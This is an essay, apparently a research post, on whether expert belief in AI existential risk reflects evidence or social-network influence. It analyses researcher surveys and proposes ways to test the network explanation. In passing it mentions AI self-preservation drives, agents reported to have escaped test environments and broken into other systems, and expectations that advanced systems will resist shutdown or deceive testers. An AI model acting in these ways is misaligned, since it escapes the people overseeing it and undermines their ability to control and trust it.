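The wording effects support the same conclusion. When Grace and colleagues asked about extinction or disempowerment resulting from human inability to control AI, the median answer was 10%. When they asked about AI causing the same outcome in any way, it was 5%. Losing control is only one of those ways, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, so none of them was necessarily inconsistent, but estimates that double when the question narrows are not precise measurements.

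Still, some of the results are hard to square with a belief that spreads outwards from Berkeley and Oxford:

- The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in 2016, in 2022 and again in 2023. The share of respondents who gave them at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38% between the last two surveys, although the public warnings were far louder in 2023.
- Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia gave higher medians for extinction or disempowerment, and they were also less likely to take part.
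- Asked how far other people's concerns about AI come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% of respondents said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". They don't sound like people deferring to the worriers.

The flat median is awkward for believers too. Researchers who were responding to evidence about AI systems had a great deal of new evidence between 2016 and 2023, and the typical answer didn't move. (They did become more supportive of safety research. The share who wanted society to give it a higher priority rose from 49% to 70%.)

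Other surveys have asked different questions and drawn different answers. Grace and colleagues list several of them.

| Who answered | Response rate | What they considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI authors, 2023 | 15% | Extinction or severe disempowerment | Median 5% or 10% |
| 524 AI authors, 2019 | 20% | An "extremely bad" outcome from AI that beats humans at everything | Median 2% |
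| 327 computational linguists, 2022 | 5% | Whether AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as nuclear war | 36% agreed |
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Not a mass mailing | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The question they answered left out disempowerment and only covered the period up to 2100, which explains some of the gap between their 0.38% and the 5% figure. But AI experts who answered the same question gave a median of 3%.

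An even larger survey seems at first to contradict Grace's. Researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* is subtitled "Our survey suggests not". According to Tech Brew (2025), the UCL team also complained that the "loud voices of a few powerful people" drown out the range of views among researchers. Only 4% of the people they contacted replied, according to AI Impacts, which has a rival survey and therefore an interest in criticizing this one.

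The two results are compatible. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance can still name misinformation as her biggest worry, and 86% of respondents in Grace's survey thought misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised AI Impacts for how its questions raise the subject of extinction. An open question about the biggest worry has the opposite defect, because it misses any concern that respondents rank lower.

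Opinion may have shifted since 2023, when 35% of Grace's respondents said slower progress would make them more optimistic. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys asked different questions, and a researcher can want a slowdown without fearing extinction. If the change is real, it followed three years in which AI systems improved and warnings about them increased.

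*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that a sizeable minority of national security officials fear AI will escape human control. But the institute acknowledges in *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) that it ran the survey with funding from the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organisation. The funding doesn't discredit the officials' answers, but it means the survey wasn't fully independent of the network.

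### Does learning the arguments produce the belief?

Field invited 1,090 people with a background in machine learning to take a survey, and 111 took part. Field asked them how well they knew certain terms from AI safety, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with almost any goal will pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. People who knew the term better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, with a correlation of −0.23. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest.

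Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the literature. On this reading, the arguments are good, they persuade people who learn them, and the community is worried because it has read them. But the correlation between knowing the literature and worrying about AI could equally arise because people who already find AI frightening seek out the literature.

Knowing the vocabulary may also reflect membership in the community more than understanding. "Instrumental convergence" is the community's jargon, and people mostly learn it where they also meet believers. Field recruited most of the safety researchers in the sample through one fellowship, which also funded the study. The safety researchers' average answers are all multiples of one seventh, so there were probably only seven of them, but their answers differed greatly from everyone else's. On a five-point scale of agreement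 that the risks are overstated, they averaged 1.57 and the academics 3.27.

A few safety researchers can produce most of a weak correlation. Based on Field's averages, being a safety researcher correlates at about −0.4 with calling the risks overstated. If it also correlates at 0.5 with knowing the term, which seems plausible, that alone would produce a correlation of −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2 between knowing the term and calling the risks overstated, even if knowing the term made no difference to anyone else. Even taken at face value, a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

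An experiment could separate persuasion from self-selection, and Field ran a small one. Field randomly assigned respondents to read either one of three warnings, including one by Russell, or a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Their opinions barely changed, whichever text they read. That counts somewhat against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments. But the passages took under five minutes to read, and only 87 people continued past them, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

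A longer exposure had more effect on a different audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports polls of people before and after a Harvard event, lasting about an hour, where Soares presented the case for doom and Kestin put objections to him. Both sets of answers could be matched for 89 people.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
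|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the event, familiarity had no significant relationship with people's estimates. This counts against explaining the pattern by saying that the experts had already absorbed the arguments, since they should then have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers. Afterwards, the more familiar people gave lower estimates, the reverse of Field's correlation. However, the audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and started from a median of around 50%, so it probably contained few informed sceptics. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, so some people may have raised their answers to please him. Two experts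 changing their minds is also too few to establish a trend.

The event does show how quickly the belief can spread. Newcomers moved by 12 points in one evening after hearing one insider, and their confidence also rose. A critic will call that contagion, while Soares would presumably say the newcomers were hearing a good argument for the first time.

One of Field's other results looks more like independent agreement. Although most respondents didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI. Academics averaged 3.35 on this statement and safety researchers 3.71, a small gap compared with the one on whether the risks are overstated. Many outsiders seem to accept an important premise of the case for AI risk but not its conclusion.

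### People who know the case and reject it

The arguments have not persuaded everyone who understands them. LeCun, for example, argues that today's language models lack the understanding of the physical world that real intelligence needs, that the desire to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, and that engineers will make AI safe gradually, as they did with jet engines. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have also plainly read the case for doom, which they think has no central argument. The superforecasters gave their figure of 0.38% in a tournament where they exchanged arguments with specialists for months, and the two sides ended up nearly as far apart as they had begun.

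Field's respondents gave their objections in their own words. Several said the current approach can't lead to general AI. One wrote that language models have no motivations or objectives of their own and can't reason well enough to create new knowledge. Another compared the forecasts with a naive extrapolation of Moore's law, which would eventually predict transistors smaller than physics allows. Others thought the real danger was companies using AI unethically, or slow damage to society through fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons.

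Recent progress has weakened the objection about new knowledge. Kestin and Soares note that by March 2026, AI systems had reached the level needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad and had contributed new results in theoretical physics. The objection about motives still stands, because a system can do original physics without wanting to stay switched on. The worries about slower harms also remain, which compete with belief in AI risk for attention but don't contradict it.

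These sceptics are not perfectly independent judges either. Kestin and Soares point out that people who chose careers building AI may be inclined to think it is manageable. But the sceptics' objections vary a good deal, which suggests they didn't all come from one source.

### Concern in China

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party, published an essay warning that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The essay may represent only the journal's view, and it doesn't call for slowing down.

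Party theorists don't share offices in Berkeley or depend on Coefficient's grants, but they may not have reached their view independently, because American warnings had been arriving in China for months. In September, 杨 told Chinese readers in *AI面临失控？* that OpenAI's chief scientist expected AI to be able to improve itself before long and wanted companies to slow down voluntarily. Sina's *AI一年进展或压缩到五周，辛顿、 Bengio等22位顶尖学者联名警告* (2026) carried the warning by Hinton, Bengio and others six weeks before the *Qiushi* essay. The essay's central concept, the intelligence explosion, is also Good's. Its term for the explosion, *baofa*, can mean a looser "burst", while Sina's headline uses the more literal *baozha*, which is a slight sign that the essay wasn't copied from the news.

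Some evidence comes from China. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped from testing environments and broke into other systems. It also describes a warning in a government safety framework that AI may begin to accelerate its own progress. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of these risks when the warnings from Anthropic's researchers drew attention in China.

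Beijing also had a motive to resist the idea. Thorbecke reports that it has dismissed some of the American warnings as "fearmongering" because it sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. When a journal of the ruling party repeats the idea despite that suspicion, its editors probably see some merit in it. As in Bengio's case, but on a larger scale, the argument came from outside, there was some local evidence for it, and the judgement could have gone the other way.

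### Once everyone has heard the argument

Hardly anyone who works on AI today could come to believe in AI risk without having heard of it first. Clear cases of independent discovery therefore have to come from the distant past, when there were no advanced AI systems to study. In recent cases, people can only judge the argument independently, and surveys and public statements rarely record what they believed before they encountered it, who told them about it, or what they checked for themselves. We therefore can't tell from this evidence how much of the agreement outside the community arose independently and how much spread from within it.

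Outsiders seem to support a weaker version of the belief than insiders do. The typical AI researcher in 2023 gave extinction or disempowerment a chance of 5% or 10%, while the median among the insiders at the 2026 summit was 25%. In odds, that is 1 to 19 or 1 to 9 against 1 to 3, a gap of three to six times. The dates and questions differ, but a gap that large needs explaining. Insiders may know more, people who were already worried may have joined, or the network may have pushed its members' estimates up. Since an estimate of 5% is common among researchers who have barely thought about the subject, the network could much more plausibly explain the difference between 5% and 25% than why anyone takes the danger seriously.

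## What would a network debunking of AI risk belief have to show?

If the network explains part of the gap between the typical researcher's 5% and the insiders' 25%, someone should be able to demonstrate it. A critic would have to show that the insiders hold their belief because of their network, not just that they might, and that the network influenced them in a way that makes the belief unjustified.

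A network debunking of AI risk belief would need evidence for six claims. The first three are that the model's mechanism, inputs and outputs match the real community. The other three, which support the debunking conclusion, are that the network explains the belief better than rival accounts do, that similar people placed elsewhere end up with different beliefs, and that the community would have believed in AI risk even if the direct evidence had pointed against it.

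Modellers distinguish such validation from verification, which means checking that the program does what its designer intended. Šešelja mentions a well-known simulation of how scientists divide their work, in which other researchers later found a coding error. Zollman's model is short and several teams have rebuilt it, so the difficulty here is validation.

### Do believers reason like the agents?

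A debunker who relies on Zollman's mechanism has to identify an option that believers stopped testing. The best candidate is probably the hypothesis that ordinary engineering will keep advanced AI under control. Someone could check this by counting, year by year, the community's research projects that might have found evidence that advanced AI can be controlled. The mechanism applies only if that count fell close to zero. If many safety researchers spend their careers testing methods of control, as seems likely, the mechanism doesn't fit.

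Testing Assaad's mechanism, in which people count the same verdicts again and again, would require an experiment. Researchers could tell members of the community that a respected colleague has raised her estimate of the danger, without giving her reasons. A randomly chosen half would hear this once. The rest would hear it from three people and learn that all three were repeating her. If one report multiplies a person's odds by 1.5, three reports of the same judgement should still multiply them by 1.5, raising an estimate of 25% to 33%. Someone who treats each report as new evidence would multiply the odds by about 3.4 and end up at 53%. If the two halves gave the same answers, the debunker could no longer rely on the mechanism closest to what critics suspect.

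Nobody seems to have run such an experiment. Navaie reports that Ahmed and colleagues noted that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. That is suggestive, but people can trust a colleague's verdict without counting it twice.

The simulated members would also have to argue with one another. In most models scientists only exchange results, whereas philosophers who describe real scientific communication often emphasise criticism, as Šešelja points out. If readers of a forum attack each other's posts, a model of that forum without criticism leaves out one of the main ways they might find mistakes.

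### Who influenced whom, and when

The model also needs realistic inputs, above all a map of the network that shows when each link existed. For example, Michalski, Serwata and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Network Epistemology*, ran Zollman's model on 110 days of recorded contacts between real people. Each contact creates a link that weakens as people forget. In one illustration, a link starts at a strength of 0.4 and vanishes ten days later, when it reaches 0.1, unless the two people meet again. With exponential forgetting, its strength therefore halves every five days. Agents who lose all their links stop experimenting until they gain a new one.

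The changing links affected the outcome. Some agents remained uninformed, groups that had lost contact settled on different answers, and in some runs the group reached agreement only because the links had changed. A single snapshot of the AI risk community, however detailed, could therefore mislead.

Much of the data for a dated map already exists. Forum archives record who replied to whom and when, and citations, grant databases and employment histories are dated too. Šešelja cites a modeller who used records of this kind, calibrating a model of research funding with publication data. Beliefs are harder to date because few people wrote down an estimate every year. Archives also don't record the readers who never post. A survey could ask members when they first heard the arguments, from whom, and what they thought beforehand, though people remember their old opinions badly.

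Coefficient, the community's largest funder, has done some surveys of its own. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of its staff, says they suggest that past programmes had "large and predictable effects" on people who now work on AI safety. The writer is arguing for more such programmes and so has an interest in this finding, but a debunker would be glad to accept it. The finding concerns careers rather than beliefs, though, and a course can persuade someone who was already worried about AI to change jobs.

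If most members were already worried before they had any ties to the community, the network could not have caused their worry. The debunking argument would also be weaker if there were few links between members of the kind the mechanism requires.

A debunker would have to know how strongly each piece of evidence about AI points one way or the other, because the Zollman effect depends on weak evidence. That may be impossible. Doctors can judge a treatment by counting recoveries, but nobody has comparable data on civilisations that built superintelligence, and researchers who look at the same experiment disagree about whether it is alarming at all.

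### Reproducing the past and predicting the future

Given realistic inputs, the model should reproduce the history of the belief. For about two decades few people held it, and then it spread quickly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The simulation should not end with everyone certain of doom, because insiders still disagree. Their estimates at the 2026 summit ranged from 5% to 95%, and the same circles produced accelerationists who think the danger is small.

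Matching the growth curve alone would prove little, because slow growth followed by a surge can happen when friends persuade friends and also when thousands of people react separately to the same news. A map of who knows whom, with the date each person came to believe, could help separate these explanations. If each believing friend has a 5% chance per year of persuading someone, a person with five such friends has a 23% chance of being persuaded that year, and a person with none has no chance. If people are reacting separately to ChatGPT, both people should be about equally likely to change their minds. This comparison is imperfect, because someone with five worried friends probably resembles them in other ways that could also explain the belief.

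The model should then predict something its designer didn't already know. She could fit it to data up to 2020, for example, and test whether it predicts who became worried from 2021 to 2026. Its predictions have to beat simple alternatives, such as assuming that the existing trend will continue, which can be hard. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 2022 tournament where superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%. Individual forecasters there failed to beat either a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. If a model of the AI risk community did no better than a straight line through the survey results, its network would not be improving the predictions.

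### Ruling out the rivals

Members of the community might agree because the arguments are sound, because they have seen the same evidence, or because people who were already worried joined. Frey and Šešelja observe that an abstract model can at best add to the possible explanations for an event. To choose among the explanations, one has to find observations that they predict differently.

| What to measure | If the network misled people | If worried people joined | If the arguments are sound |
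|---|---|---|---|
| Members' estimates before their first contact | Ordinary | Already high | Ordinary |
| Estimates of former members, years after leaving | Probably lower | Still high | Still high |
| Estimates of able strangers who study the arguments alone | Little change | Little change | Higher |

No single row is decisive, and several explanations may be partly true. People can also hear a sound argument through their network and judge it well, so showing that members learned the argument from friends wouldn't be enough to debunk their belief.

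The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people who disagreed about the danger tried to work out why. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. After two months of discussion, neither side had moved far. Though the study is small, it is evidence against the simplest versions of two explanations. If the worried side had merely known facts that the sceptics lacked, sharing them should have closed much of the gap. The sceptics should also have become worried if contact with believers were enough to produce the belief.

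Their starting points may explain more. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 208 in odds. As with Tess and Ruth, sharing evidence that both sides interpret the same way would leave that factor unchanged. But two months of structured debate between opponents is very different from years among friends, so the study is weaker evidence about slower social influence.

One could also test whether people believe in AI risk for the reasons they give. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down speakers' views on AI risk into chains of reasoning. Three speakers argued that a failure of AI safety would be irreversible. Some of the sceptics' chains are themselves small debunking arguments, with two speakers attributing the fear to fiction and culture, and one to male status anxiety. An experimenter could use such a list to give believers a strong objection to one of their own premises and see whether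 their estimates of the risk fall. If they accepted several objections without changing their estimates, the reasons they gave were probably not why they believed. The experimenter would have to allow for people with several independent arguments, who can reasonably lose one and remain worried.

### Applicants who nearly got in

G. A. Cohen nearly went to Harvard, so he could wonder what he would have believed if he had. To learn how the AI risk community affects people's beliefs, one would want to compare many people who joined more or less by luck with similar people who didn't join. The polls by Kestin and Soares can't provide this comparison because everyone they polled had attended the talk.

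AI safety training programmes may offer a better comparison. They reject most applicants, and the last person admitted probably differs very little from the first person turned away. BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, reports in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* that 20% of its strongest participants were rated only "neutral" when they applied, compared with 25% of all participants. The ratings predicted performance only slightly, so luck must matter a good deal near the cutoff.

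A regression discontinuity design compares people just above a cutoff with people just below it. Conn, Lovison and Mo (2020), in *How Teach for America Affects Beliefs About Education*, used this design to study a programme that places graduates as teachers in poor American schools for two years. Applicants received a numerical score, and neither they nor the staff knew the cutoff. Those just above it were 30 percentage points more likely to take part than those just below. Some accepted applicants declined and some applicants below the cutoff got in anyway, so the researchers divided the difference in beliefs across the cutoff by 0.3 to find the effect of taking part. For example, a difference of 3.6 points would imply an effect of 12 points.

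That was roughly the size of the effect on support for expanding charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. Taking part lowered support from about 66 to 54 on a scale from 0 to 100. It made no clear difference to people's views on teachers' unions or performance pay. Only 21% of the applicants completed the survey, but that was still 19,332 people.

For AI risk, the study could run as follows:

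1. Several programmes give every applicant a score and agree on a cutoff before anyone makes decisions.
2. An independent team asks all applicants for their estimate of the danger, and promises not to show the answers to the programmes. Otherwise applicants might write what they think the selectors want to read.
3. Eighteen months later, the team asks everyone again, including those who were rejected.
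4. It compares people close to the cutoff, and adjusts for rejected applicants who joined a similar programme elsewhere.

Suppose 80% of people just above the cutoff take part in a programme and 40% of those just below it do. Eighteen months later, the two groups' average estimates are 24% and 18%. The 6-point difference comes from a 40-point difference in participation, so taking part raised people's estimates by about 6/0.4 = 15 points.

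Such a study needs many people because estimates of the danger vary so much. With a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers would need about 270 people on each side of the cutoff for an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference. Using the answers from step 2 could cut this to about 140 if people's earlier and later estimates correlate at 0.7. But the analysis also has to allow for any tendency of beliefs to vary with the score, which may triple the number needed. Most programmes take far fewer people at a time, so they would have to pool their applicants over several years.

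The programmes already have application scores and contact details, but none appears to have published a comparison of the applicants it accepted with those it rejected. Some of their records may be unsuitable for this comparison. For example, BlueDot changed its application form partway through a round, and programmes where mentors pick their trainees may have no common cutoff.

If the two groups ended up with the same beliefs, the debunker could no longer say that these programmes produce AI risk belief. The network might still have shaped applicants' beliefs earlier, since people who apply for a safety programme have usually spent time on the forums. The design also measures the effect only on borderline applicants. Strong candidates whom every programme would accept, and people who have never heard of AI safety, might respond differently.

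### A clear effect would still have two readings

An effect of 15 points would show that people's beliefs depended on whether they got in. That is close to what the debunker wanted, but it wouldn't show that the beliefs were unjustified, because a good medical school also changes what its students believe about disease.

The research on Teach For America has the same ambiguity. *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes* (Dobbie and Fryer, 2015) used the programme's cutoff and found that taking part made people more optimistic about the prospects of poor children. Whether that optimism is justified depends on how poor children actually fare, which comparing their teachers' opinions cannot show. *When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?* (Mo and Conn, 2018), with more than 32,000 respondents, found that participants became more likely to think American society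 unfair. Mo and Conn interpret this as privileged people learning to see what poor people see. A hostile reader could cite the same data as evidence that the organisation had taught recruits its ideology.

How someone interprets the result depends partly on what she already thinks about AI. Suppose two observers each think a programme is equally likely to follow the evidence or to spread alarm regardless of it. A programme that follows the evidence has a 90% chance of raising trainees' estimates of the danger if the danger is real, and a 10% chance if it isn't. An alarmist programme always raises them. Both observers then learn that the programme raised its trainees' estimates.

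| Observer | Danger is real: before | Danger is real: after | Programme is alarmist: before | Programme is alarmist: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Believer | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The sceptic becomes much more suspicious of the programme, because she didn't expect an honest one to find much to worry about, while the believer becomes hardly more suspicious. Both also become a little more confident that the danger is real, since an honest programme might have produced the same result. So the debunker can't use the experiment to debunk the belief unless she also relies on a view about AI or has separate evidence about how the programme teaches.

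She could look for that evidence by testing what trainees learn. Both sets of applicants could predict the results of unpublished safety experiments. If those who got in predicted better, the programme had taught them something true about AI systems. If they were more alarmed but predicted no better, or if they kept expecting worse behaviour than the experiments found, the debunker would have a much stronger case. Good predictions about today's systems still wouldn't show that trainees were right about a future catastrophe.

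### If the evidence had gone the other way

A complete debunking has to show that the AI risk community, like the man who dreamed about the bridge, would have been just as worried if the direct evidence had been reassuring. If so, the community's agreement is no evidence at all. Showing only that the network influenced people is not enough to establish this.

A modeller can change the quality of drug B and run the simulation again, but nobody can rerun the history of AI research, so a debunker has to look at smaller episodes in which the evidence could have gone either way. Under the rules of probability, a person's present estimate must equal the probability-weighted average of the estimates she expects to hold later. If she puts the danger at 25%, and sees a 30% chance that an experiment will raise her estimate to 39%, she must expect the opposite result to lower it to 19%. If members of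 a community grow more worried by the same amount whether an experiment goes badly or well, they aren't responding to its result.

To apply the test, researchers would have to record people's expectations before the results came in. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration did something close to this when they looked for questions, answerable by 2030, whose answers would change their minds. If the worried participants get the reassuring answers they named, keeping their estimate at 20% will be evidence of insensitivity, while lowering it will count against the debunker. The same goes for the sceptics if the answers are alarming.

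Past surprises are less useful because people can reinterpret them afterwards. At the Harvard event, Kestin asked whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, since they learn from human writing and may understand human goals better. A critic might ask why this potentially good news didn't reassure the community more. Believers can reply that understanding what people want is different from wanting it too, or that faster progress cancelled out the good news. Without a record of what believers expected beforehand, nobody can tell whether either reply is a fair reading of the evidence or an excuse.

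### Who has judged AI well so far?

Past forecasts offer one of the few ways to assess people's judgement without first deciding who is right about catastrophe. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. In December 2024, for example, the median answer among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who co-founded a careers charity in the effective altruism movement, had given AI a 7% chance of solving a famous problem by the end of 2027.

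The Forecasting Research Institute found similar results. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI made on four benchmarks, compared with 24.6% from experts. Not every group did badly. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for a very hard mathematics benchmark was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%, but the median forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 percentage points too low.

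These records weaken one kind of scepticism, since someone who dismissed AI risk because she thought powerful AI was many decades away should probably reconsider. But a forecaster who is right about the pace of progress can still be wrong about whether it causes a catastrophe. The probability of a catastrophe is the probability that sufficiently powerful AI arrives multiplied by the probability that it then causes one. If a superforecaster's 0.38% assumed only a 50% chance that such AI would arrive this century, making its arrival certain would raise her estimate to 0.76%, still well below the experts' 3%. Most of the disagreement would have to be about what happens after it arrives, unless she also thinks that faster progress makes AI more dangerous by leaving less time to prepare.

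The tournament allowed a direct check because the same people had answered both kinds of question. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. Many of the 38 questions concerned other subjects, such as climate technology, where forecasters had been too optimistic about progress. The four AI benchmarks also tend to rise together, so they provide fewer than four independent tests.

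Forecasts about the behaviour of AI systems would be more relevant. Believers expect more capable systems to resist shutdown or deceive the people testing them, while sceptics mostly expect engineers to fix such problems as they arise. If both sides made predictions about this with deadlines, how accurate they were would be evidence about the arguments for catastrophe as well as the speed of progress.

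### What critics can conclude from less

Critics can fairly object that hardly any belief faces demands like these. Greenberg showed without a simulation that the authority of a claim about muscle disease was unfounded. It also seems odd to ask critics for a dated map of a community whose members have never shown that they reached their views independently.

The answer depends on what the critic claims. If she claims that believers are unjustified because of their network, she has to rule out the rival explanations and show that their belief is insensitive to evidence. She also has to validate any simulation she uses to support her case. She needs to show far less if she claims that outsiders should give less weight to the believers' agreement.

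The outsider described earlier starts with a credence of 0.2 and would raise it to 0.82 if she trusted the experts' consensus. That increase depends on her assumption that the experts had a 0.9 chance of agreeing if the claim was true and a 0.05 chance if it was false. Now she begins to suspect that the community would have had a 0.9 chance of agreeing whether or not the claim was true.

| Chance that they would have agreed either way | Factor by which their agreement multiplies the odds | Her probability for the claim |
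|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 6.7 | 0.63 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 1.9 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.20 |

A 30% suspicion cuts the factor from 18 to 3, so most of the discount doesn't require proof. Ordinary facts may justify a suspicion of that size without Zollman's model. People who find AI risk implausible seldom join the community, many members depend on the same funders, and the organisers of the 2026 summit acknowledged that they had selected for concern.

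An outsider may not feel able to choose between 10% and 50%. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mostly from ignorance, and that a single probability can hide this. Its example is a die with a star on one side, no star on two others, and three sides that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. In the same way, the outsider could say that the experts' agreement leaves her probability somewhere between 0.20 and 0.82. A how-possibly model gives her a reason to include the lower end of that range, but not to settle there.

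Even a complete discount would only return her to her starting point of 0.2, and she should ask whether she got that number from another group whose members had reasons to agree.

Believers can't treat an unproven debunking as support for their view, which would still need direct evidence even if all six tests went against the critic. Critics would need help with most of the tests, because organisations inside the community hold the application scores, survey answers and grant records. If those organisations refused to share them with a competent and independent team, an outsider would have some reason to keep discounting the community's agreement.
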